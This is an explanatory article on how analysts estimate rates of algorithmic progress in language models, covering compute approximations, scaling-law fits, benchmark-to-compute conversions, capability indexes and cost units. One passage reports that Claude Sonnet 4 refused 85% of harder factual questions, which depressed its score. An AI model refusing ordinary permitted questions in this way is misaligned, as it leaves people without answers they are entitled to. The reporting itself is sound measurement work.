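# Statistical methods for estimating rates of algorithmic progress

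## What an estimate of algorithmic progress measures

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the resources needed to train a system to a given level of performance. Suppose one developer needs a thousand machines for a month to train a language model, and three years later another developer needs only a hundred of the same machines for a month to train an equally good one. Training has become ten times more efficient. The gain may come from a better network design or training procedure. Many estimates also count better training text, which is why Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress".

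Analysts can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They can estimate it from published models, or train old and new kinds of models themselves and compare them. Both methods need a measure of the resources used and a measure of performance.

### Compute, loss and scores

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication.

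Developers often keep C to themselves, but N and D give a good approximation to it:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which counted the operations in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Running one token through the network takes about 2N operations, because each of the N parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

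The 6ND approximation omits some of the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared it with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. For Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 6ND gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

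The definition of N can cause larger errors than the approximation. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. Embeddings are a small share of the parameters in a large model but may be a larger share in a small one. Mixing the two conventions across a dataset that runs from small old models to large new ones will therefore produce a drift in C unrelated to algorithms.

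The basic measure of performance is loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct next token in text it did not see in training. Lower loss is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this model has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A downstream score measures performance on a task such as answering exam questions or writing code, usually as the percentage of correct answers.

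### The scaling law

Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor because the next word of a text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a network of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large the penalties are. The exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow, so doubling N divides the first penalty by 2^α. The analyst has to estimate all five constants from training runs.

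*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. The refit gave E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, compared with β = 0.28 in the original paper. The original estimates were inaccurate because the optimisation routine stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper made the match to the data even worse. The corrected constants are still imprecise (the standard error on B is 1,293). *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that fits of almost equal quality can imply very different compute requirements far outside the data.

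With the corrected constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Most of that is E (1.817), which more compute cannot reduce. Only the remaining 0.16 can be reduced, so a difference in loss that seems trivial can correspond to a large difference in compute.

The formula also yields a curve of performance against compute. For any fixed budget C there is one division between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss. Putting that division back into the formula leaves

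L = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

where K is a constant built from the others. With the corrected exponents γ is about 0.18, so ten times more compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by roughly a third.

### Reading a gain off two curves

On a graph with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the old training method produces a rising curve. A better method produces a curve of the same shape further to the left.

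In a hypothetical example, an old method scores 50 points on a test at 10²² FLOP and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A new method scores 57 with the same compute. The vertical gap between their curves is 7 points, which is hard to interpret because 7 points may be a much larger advance on one test than on another. The horizontal gap is easier to interpret. The old method reaches 57 points at 5 × 10²² FLOP, so it needs five times the compute to match the new method. This factor of 5 is the compute-equivalent gain.

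Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set the procedure out in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C and with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach p*.
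4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The measure was devised for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the same calculation works for any change of method. Both models have to make the best use of their compute budgets. If the old model was badly tuned, part of the measured gain comes from correcting the poor tuning.

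Step 3 is the hard one because often nobody has trained the old method at C′, so the analyst must extrapolate the old curve. Published results sometimes allow only a lower bound. For example, if the improved model beats an old-style model that used eight times the compute, the gain is more than eight. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make the improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help on many tasks.

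Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the physical compute. In the example, the new method turns 10²² FLOP into 5 × 10²² effective FLOP, measured in units of the old method. In the scaling law, a method with gain m has loss E + K/(mC)^γ, which equals the old method's loss at compute C′ = mC for every C. The curves are parallel in the sense that one number, m, describes the gain at every scale. Some gains may instead grow with compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports, and a figure for such a gain means little without the compute level and the reference method.

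### From a gain to a rate

A rate of progress is a gain divided over time, and writers express it in several ways. Let g be the annual factor, so that the compute needed for fixed performance falls to 1/g of its former value each year. Then:

- doubling time in months = 12 ln 2 / ln g
- annual factor from a doubling time of T months: g = 2^(12/T)
- orders of magnitude a year = log₁₀ g

The doubling time of effective compute and the halving time of required compute are the same number.

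Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months. This gives g = 2^1.5, or about 2.83 per year, which is 0.45 orders of magnitude per year. Over 9.6 years the requirement halves 14.4 times, for a total factor of 2^14.4, or about 22,000. Small differences in the rate have a large effect on the total over a long period. The paper's unrounded median halving time is 8.4 months, which gives a factor of only about 13,000 over the same 9.6 years.

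Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their rates of doubling add. If physical compute doubles every 6 months and efficiency every 8, effective compute doubles about every 3.4 months, or 1/(1/6 + 1/8).

### Progress as a residual

Economists have long measured something similar. In growth accounting, they subtract the contributions of added labour and capital from the growth of output and call the remainder total factor productivity. RAND describes it as the "residual" and as the best available proxy for technological progress, though the calculation includes no direct measure of technology.

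Algorithmic progress is estimated as a residual, the part of capability growth that growth in compute doesn't explain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models capability as Y = F(AC), where C is training compute, A is the multiplier that turns it into effective compute, and F is the curve that relates effective compute to capability. An analyst has data on Y and C, and infers A as the value that makes the equation hold. Because AI output has no natural unit, the analyst must use F to translate performance into compute, and if F has the wrong shape, the estimate of A absorbs the error.

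Every definition of A includes new architectures and optimisers. A usually also includes better data and tuning, in which a team spends longer finding good settings for an unchanged design. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for a large part of the measured gains.

The estimate also includes effects that an analyst would rather exclude. Developers can train models towards popular benchmarks, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. If the analyst counts only the small model's training run, C omits the large model's compute, and the resulting gain looks like efficiency.

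Measurement error makes estimates least reliable when the models compared are close together in time and their compute is uncertain. Suppose the true rate is a factor of 2.83 a year and an analyst overstates the older model's compute by a factor of two. The estimate doubles to 5.66 if the models are one year apart, but rises only to 3.04 if they are 9.6 years apart. An error that inflates both models' compute by the same factor cancels out.

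### Six routes to an estimate

Observational estimates use models that other people chose to train and publish. These include the large models that matter most, but developers' choices about how to train them can bias the estimates. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the statistical model of Ho and colleagues makes efficiency depend only on the date, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and understates progress. If they train on less data because their methods are better, the fit overstates progress.

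In an experimental estimate, the investigator sets both the method and the budget, which removes that problem, but few investigators can afford runs near the size of the largest commercial ones. Some experiments rebuild whole training recipes (the architecture, the optimiser and all the settings of a run) from different years. Others, called ablations, remove a single component. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* added individual innovations to a reduced version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and worked out how much more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without each one.

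Speedruns, in which contestants race to train a model to a set loss, fall between the two kinds because the rules fix the target but the contestants choose what to try. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, and suggest the training time to GPT-2's loss as one simple measure.

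| Route | What the analyst observes | What stays fixed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | Dates and training compute of published models that reach a chosen score | The score, or a narrow band around it | The cheapest published model at each date is close to the cheapest then possible |
| Augmented scaling law | Loss, parameters, tokens and date for many published models | The form of the scaling law and, in the simplest version, its exponents | Efficiency grows exponentially with date and is equal across developers |
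| Regression on capability scores | A score that combines many tests, with training compute and date | Compute, by statistical adjustment | The score depends on effective compute through a curve of known shape |
| Retraining | Loss of old and new recipes in the investigator's own runs | Data, test text and compute budgets | The rebuilt recipes are faithful and well tuned, and small runs are a guide to large ones |
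| Ablation | Loss with and without one component | The rest of the recipe | The gain depends little on which other components are present |
| Speedrun | Successive record times to a set loss | The target loss and, usually, the data and hardware | Gains at one small target carry over to other targets and larger models |

The first three routes are observational and the next two are experimental. Published rates differ widely, partly because these routes hold different things fixed. A retraining study that uses one dataset throughout excludes gains from better data, while a fixed-score study of published models includes them.

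## Choosing a performance measure: loss or downstream scores

Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure performance either by loss on text or by scores on tests. Loss is easier to convert into compute, while scores are closer to what people want from a language model. Each measure also reflects some gains that the other does not, so the choice affects both the estimated rate and its precision.

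### What loss can compare

Every token in the test text contributes to the average loss, so a long text gives a precise figure. Loss also falls gradually as models improve, even among models too weak to answer an exam question. The scaling law specifies the form of the relationship between loss and compute, so a difference in loss is easy to convert into a compute-equivalent gain.

The difficulty is that loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer with a large vocabulary cuts a page into fewer, longer tokens, and each of these is harder to predict because it contains more text. Two equally good models can therefore have different losses. Bits per byte removes this problem by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

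bits per byte = L × T / (B ln 2)

L is the loss per token, T is the number of tokens in the test text and B is its length in bytes (a plain English letter is one byte). Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 with a tokenizer that averages four bytes per token, and another has a loss of 2.3 with five bytes per token. The first model has 0.72 bits per byte and the second has 0.66, so the second predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

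The tokenizer also affects the compute needed for training. Training compute grows with the number of tokens, so at a given size, a model whose tokens average five bytes can train on 25% more text with the same compute than one whose tokens average four. Comparing models by bits per byte includes this saving in the measured benefit of the better tokenizer.

A model's measured loss depends on context length, the amount of preceding text the model can use. If an evaluator cuts the test text into blocks of 512 tokens, the model has almost no preceding text to use at the start of each block. Blocks of 4,096 tokens have one-eighth as many starts, so the average loss usually falls even though the model is the same. An analyst comparing models from different years should either give them all the same context length or count longer context as one of the improvements being estimated.

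Choosing the test text is harder. A model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data, so a test on encyclopaedia articles favours a model trained on encyclopaedias, whether or not that corpus produces the better model. If a developer removes spam and repetitive pages from a web corpus, the resulting model may answer questions better but have a higher loss on unfiltered web text, because it has seen less text of the kind that was removed. A researcher who measured progress by that loss would then count an improvement in data as a decline.

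### What downstream scores add

Researchers can use downstream scores to compare models with different tokenizers and training corpora, because every model answers the same questions. These scores also reflect gains from post-training, the stage after the main training run in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

But downstream scores have a floor. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%, and weak models bunch together just above that. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, includes results for four models of about a billion parameters that all score between 31% and 34% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions on academic subjects. Two of them, Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B-0724, are less than one point apart on MMLU. The OLMo model is 19.5 points ahead on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation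 of a passage, but 9.9 points behind on ARC-Easy, an easy science test. An analyst comparing the two models could infer almost no difference, a large advance or a decline, depending on the test.

Scores bunch together again near the top of the range. Errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Test conditions also affect downstream scores. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gave factual questions to 30 pairs of models, each pair being the same model with and without extended reasoning. Turning reasoning on changed scores by between −11.0 and +17.3 points. Refusals also have a large effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and the later Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, but Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at one of the harder levels, compared with 15% for the earlier model. Li attributes most of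 the gap to refusals, assuming that the later model knows at least as much.

Post-training creates a further problem because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Epoch AI considers the public data too thin to establish a trend. If an analyst uses a score that includes the effects of post-training but counts only the compute of the main training run, the estimated gain is too large by the ratio of total compute to counted compute. For example, if post-training added 50% to the compute of the main run, the gain would be overestimated by a factor of 1.5.

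### Contamination and training on the test task

A score can rise because the test questions were in the training data, a problem called contamination. *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?* measured the effect by training models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on data that contained test examples, repeated up to 144 times. Minor contamination inflated scores when model size and data followed the Chinchilla scaling laws. However, enough additional training data could remove the inflation, even from examples repeated 144 times. Many recent models train on much more text per parameter than the Chinchilla proportions, so a few leaked questions may distort their scores less than expected.

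Outsiders can also detect contamination. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, add examples from a dataset to the model's prompt and observe how its confidence on that dataset changes. The examples usually raise confidence if the model was not trained on the dataset, and may lower it if it was.

Even if no test questions have leaked, developers can raise scores by training on similar material, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". It can confound an estimate of progress if newer models have had more of it than older ones. Suppose an old model scores 50% and a new one with the same training compute scores 60%. If the old model would also reach 60% after the same practice, the whole difference comes from preparation for the test.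 An analyst can check for this by fine-tuning both models (training them a little further) on the same practice questions before comparing them.

Whether to make this correction depends on what the estimate is for. Adding practice questions improves the training data and reduces the compute needed to reach a given score on that test, but this reduction is a poor guide to the compute needed for other tasks. Epoch AI guesses that training aimed at benchmarks causes progress to be overstated somewhat, but not greatly, since models generalise to some extent beyond the tests.

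### Converting a score into a compute gain

The floor and ceiling mean that a percentage score can't keep rising by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. It tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, faster in the middle and slow again near the top. The logit transform straightens this curve:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has a logit of 0 and a score of 60% has a logit of 0.405. If the old method gains s logits for every tenfold increase in compute, an improvement of Δ logits has a compute-equivalent gain of

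gain = 10^(Δ/s)

If tenfold compute adds one logit, the rise from 50% to 60% is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.405, or about 2.5. If tenfold compute adds two logits, the same rise is equivalent to a factor of 1.6. Doubling s, the number of logits added by tenfold compute, always reduces the equivalent compute factor to its square root. The starting score also matters. A rise from 85% to 95% is also ten points, but it is 1.21 logits, which is equivalent to about 16 times the compute at one logit per tenfold and 4 times at two.

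The analyst has to estimate s from models that share a training method and differ in compute. Epoch AI describes a similar calculation for gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did in 2020, with the same amount of training compute. The calculation converts this difference into a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models.

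Benchmark scores need to be corrected for guessing before they are converted into a compute gain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, 7.6 points more than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same training compute. The raw scores are 0.33 logits apart, which implies a gain of 2.1 if s, the number of logits by which tenfold compute raises the score, is one. But MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Rescaling the scores so that 25% becomes zero gives 56.8% and 46.7%, which are 0.41 logits apart, and the gain becomes 2.6 if s is still one. In practice, the analyst would have to re-estimate s after rescaling. The gain also varies by subject. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic, where the gain would be less than 1.

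Small tests make the result very uncertain. Suppose the scores of 50% and 60% come from 200 questions each, and treat the answers as independent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.80 logits. At one logit per tenfold compute, that corresponds to a gain by a factor of 1.02 to 6.3. With 16,000 questions each, the interval for the gain narrows to between 2.3 and 2.8. Both intervals ignore uncertainty in s.

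### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark that distinguishes between the models of 2020 is usually too easy for those of 2025, so no single test covers a long period well. Test designers in education face a similar problem when different students sit different exams. They can address it with item response theory, which estimates student ability and question difficulty together.

Ho, Denain and colleagues applied the idea to whole benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses their method with continuously updated data. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

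score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b controls how quickly the score rises with capability, and is steeper for a benchmark whose questions are similar in difficulty. With a single benchmark, the method reduces to the logit transform.

The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The researchers excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they were too weakly connected to the rest. The remaining models link the benchmarks. A model from 2020 and one from 2025 may have no informative benchmark in common, but models from the years between share some with each.

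The data can't determine the scale's units or zero point. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The Epoch Capabilities Index rescales the results to make them easier to read.

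On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The formula predicts that they will score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a difference of only ten percentage points. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it predicts 23% and 88%.

This method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. It works fairly well on average, explaining 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer that specialises in programming will therefore appear to make faster progress on an index with many programming tests.

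The basic formula also sets the floor of every benchmark at 0%. A model that guesses on a four-option test gets 25%, which places it only 1.1 logits below a score of 50%, even though its answers are no evidence of ability. On new benchmarks, almost every model scores near the floor, so the fit has little information and probably overestimates their difficulty.

The method uses each benchmark's average score rather than the answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The published averages also come from evaluations with different prompts and software.

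Even a perfect capability index would need a way to convert gains in the index into equivalent increases in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and they estimate the slope from families of models trained in the same way. Their estimated rate of progress is very sensitive to that slope.

### The Densing Law

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that the "capability density" of the best open models doubled about every 3.3 months, which is the fastest well-known estimate from downstream scores. According to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, a later version covering 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 put the doubling time at about 3.5 months.

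Density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's score, divided by the number the model actually has. The first version covered 29 models and five benchmarks in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fit a scaling law to their loss on worked answers to the test questions.
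2. Fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. The reference models are too small to do much better than guessing, so this step uses larger models with the same vocabulary.
3. Take the score of the model under study, convert it to a loss, and solve for the parameters that a reference model trained on one trillion tokens would need.
4. Divide by the model's actual number of parameters.

The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached at each date. In one of their examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, used about 35% as many parameters to match Mistral-7B, which was released four months earlier.

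The main limitation of density for estimating algorithmic progress is that it measures savings in parameters, not in training compute. A developer can improve a small model by training it on more text, which raises both its density and its training compute. If a new model matches an old one with half the parameters and ten times the tokens, its density is twice as high but its training took five times the compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to larger and better datasets, and note that Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens while Llama-3 used 15 trillion.

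They also acknowledge that some developers include instruction data in the main training run, which may contaminate the benchmarks, and leave this problem to future work. They include only models without separate post-training, which only partly avoids this problem.

A doubling time of 3.5 months corresponds to a factor of 10.8 a year, compared with the 2.83 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for required compute. This comparison does not isolate the effect of using scores instead of loss, because the two studies also count different resources, cover different periods and include different models. The period alone can change the estimate considerably. Using MMLU throughout, Xiao and colleagues found that density doubled about every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT and every 95 days afterwards.

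### How much the choice of test changes the rate

Li makes a more direct comparison, using published scores for open models to estimate how much each test score rose per month among models with the same number of parameters.

| Test | What it mainly tests | Models | Rise in points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
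| MMLU | Exam questions | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's own test | Facts of increasing obscurity | 93 | 0.09 |

Scores on reasoning-heavy tests rose quickly while factual recall barely changed. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a skill into fewer parameters, but an arbitrary fact, such as the year a small museum opened, takes a certain amount of storage however good the training is.

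Gains in points are hard to compare across tests because the tests use different subsets of models and a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on another, especially near a floor or ceiling. Expressing the gain in parameters gives a fairer comparison with the Densing Law. In a slightly larger set of 100 models, scores on Li's test rose by 0.13 points a month and by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. A year's gain from newer methods was therefore equivalent to multiplying the parameters by about 1.3, with a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 1.8, whereas a 3.5-month doubling implies a factor of 10.8.

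Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of the analysis and found many faults in it. They judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, and removing those questions and fixing a scoring error greatly reduced Li's estimates of the size of commercial models. But the trend over time stayed near zero in every check, including those that adjusted for differences between developers. They dispute Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, arguing that the law was never meant to cover factual recall.

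Both sets of results hold parameters fixed and vary the training data, so neither gives a rate in compute. They also compare downstream tests with each other rather than with loss. Isolating the effect of choosing loss over scores would require measuring the same models both ways, over the same period and with the same compute counts.

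## Choosing a cost unit: FLOP, hours or dollars

After choosing a level of performance, an analyst must choose a unit for the resources used to reach it. Most estimates of algorithmic progress use FLOP, but some use training time or money. The same pair of training runs can show very different gains in the three units, because gains measured in hours include hardware improvements, and gains measured in dollars also include changes in hardware prices.

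### Operations and time

A FLOP count depends on the calculation, not the machine. If a developer repeats a training run on chips that are twice as fast, the count stays the same, so progress measured in FLOP excludes hardware improvements. But it also excludes any method that saves time without reducing the number of operations.

FlashAttention is the standard example of an algorithm that saves time without saving arithmetic. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others in the text. The usual method writes a large table of intermediate results to the chip's main memory and reads it back, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in faster memory on the processor. It does slightly more arithmetic because it recalculates some values instead of storing them. Steven Byrnes, an AI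 safety researcher, writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the original version apparently made some training setups three times faster and sped up others by less. An analyst who estimates FLOP with the formula 6ND would record no gain, because the formula depends only on the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D).

The gain appears in utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Training time equals total FLOP divided by the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation. For a fixed number of chips, therefore:

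speed-up in time = reduction in FLOP × gain in utilisation × gain in peak hardware speed

Here is an invented example with two runs that reach the same loss on 100 chips.

| | Old run | New run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.08 × 10²² | 2.16 × 10²¹ | 5 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10 × 10¹⁴ | 2 |
| Training time | 150 hours | 10 hours | 15 |
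| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $3 | 0.67 |
| Total cost | $30,000 | $3,000 | 10 |

The new run is 15 times faster, but the compute-equivalent gain is only 5. An analyst who counts better utilisation as software progress could report 7.5, as long as they state that the figure includes it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* notes that hardware and algorithmic efficiency gains multiply, so an analyst who knows one can divide the total by it to get the other.

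Numerical precision makes it harder to separate hardware gains from algorithmic ones. Many chips can do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, so a recipe that trains successfully at 8 bits roughly doubles the peak speed available on the same chip. Because the FLOP count doesn't change, this looks like a hardware gain, even though researchers had to adapt the algorithm to get it. Timed training contests usually fix the hardware, but their times still include gains from precision and utilisation.

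### From hours to dollars

The cost of a run is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price per chip. That price covers the chip, electricity and the owner's profit. In the example, the newer chips cost 1.5 times as much per hour, so a 15-fold saving in chip-hours becomes a 10-fold saving in money. If competition pushed their price down to $2 per hour, the same as the older chips, the saving in money would rise to 15-fold without any technical change.

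Byrnes discusses Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training a small language model cheaply. Its model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By Karpathy's account, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour, for about $43,000. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight newer chips and costs $73. The reduction is 56-fold in hours, 224-fold in chip-hours and about 590-fold in dollars.

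Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold gain measured in dollars into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. If these guesses are right, a FLOP count would show a gain of about 40 times, from the algorithms and the data.

Mixing units can also lead an analyst to count the same gain twice. Suppose a developer runs its chips at 60% utilisation and then doubles their number. Communication problems in the larger cluster cut utilisation to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. The developer now performs twice as many operations a day as before. If an analyst counts the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies it by the doubling in compute, the total comes to 3-fold instead of 2-fold. Byrnes suspects that such double counting explains part of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's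 chief executive, that algorithmic progress is about 4-fold a year. Byrnes adds that he is still confused by the figure and has no experience of training language models.

A run at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5 in speed before it reaches the chip's peak, so better utilisation can't produce exponential progress for long on fixed hardware.

### Which costs to include

The analyst must also decide which compute to count toward a model. Published figures usually cover the final training run and leave out failed runs and the smaller experiments used for tuning. The omission cancels out if these add the same percentage to the old and new models, but otherwise it can change the estimated gain a great deal. Suppose an old recipe needs 100 units of compute for the final run and 20 for tuning, while a new one needs 20 and 40. The gain is a factor of 5 if only the final runs are counted,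 but a factor of 2 if tuning is included (120 divided by 60). If each developer reuses its settings for ten runs, tuning falls to 2 and 4 units per run, and the gain with tuning included is about 4.3.

Distillation makes the same problem more severe, because the teacher, the large model whose outputs train the small one, may have taken far more compute to train than the student. Suppose an old model took 10²³ FLOP to train, and a distilled student reaches the same score with 2 × 10²² FLOP. The student's training text is 100 billion tokens generated by a teacher with 100 billion parameters. At 2 operations per parameter per token, generating that text took another 2 × 10²² FLOP. Training the teacher took 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

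| Compute counted for the new model | Total FLOP | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 2 × 10²² | 5 |
| Student's training and the synthetic text | 4 × 10²² | 2.5 |
| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 7 × 10²² | 1.4 |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 3.4 × 10²³ | 0.3 |

The 2.5 is the relevant figure for a developer that already has the teacher, because the compute for training it has already been used. A developer starting from nothing has to count all the compute, and for a single student the new route takes 3.4 times as much as the old one. The third figure is reasonable if the teacher has ten equally important uses. The first is hard to defend for any purpose, since even a developer that already has the teacher needs compute to generate the text.

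The FLOP total should include the compute used to generate synthetic data from any source, including text that was later filtered out. It should also include post-training compute whenever the score reflects post-training. Data written by human experts costs money but uses no FLOP, and according to Byrnes, companies spend billions of dollars a year on it. A model trained on such data may therefore show a large efficiency gain when measured in FLOP but a much smaller one in dollars.

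### Training cost and inference cost

Running a finished model (inference) takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so the compute needed for an answer depends on the model's size and the number of tokens it generates. Training compute depends on N and on D, the number of training tokens. A developer can therefore reduce training compute by increasing inference compute, or the reverse, without any algorithmic progress.

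Under the scaling law with the corrected constants, a model with half as many parameters as Chinchilla would reach the same predicted loss if it trained on 2.6 times as many tokens. Its training would take 30% more compute, but each token of inference would take half as much. Larger savings in inference compute require more training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a tenfold saving takes 10 to 100 times more.

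Providers publish their inference prices, so there is much more data on these than on training costs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, used these prices to estimate algorithmic progress. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and used the lowest price for each model. They then multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it had used when Epoch AI tested it, which gave the cost of running a whole benchmark. This accounts for newer models often writing much longer answers.

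For each benchmark they fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

where t is time in years. The price of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main sample excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. In that sample prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but it rests on 13 observations and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which is compatible with rising prices.

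Gundlach and colleagues took two steps to get from these prices to algorithmic progress:

1. They kept only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should hold the price of these models close to the cost of the hardware. The annual factors were 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on mathematics.
2. They divided out the fall in hardware prices, which they took to be 30% a year. This left 3.2 and 3.3, or about 3 times a year.

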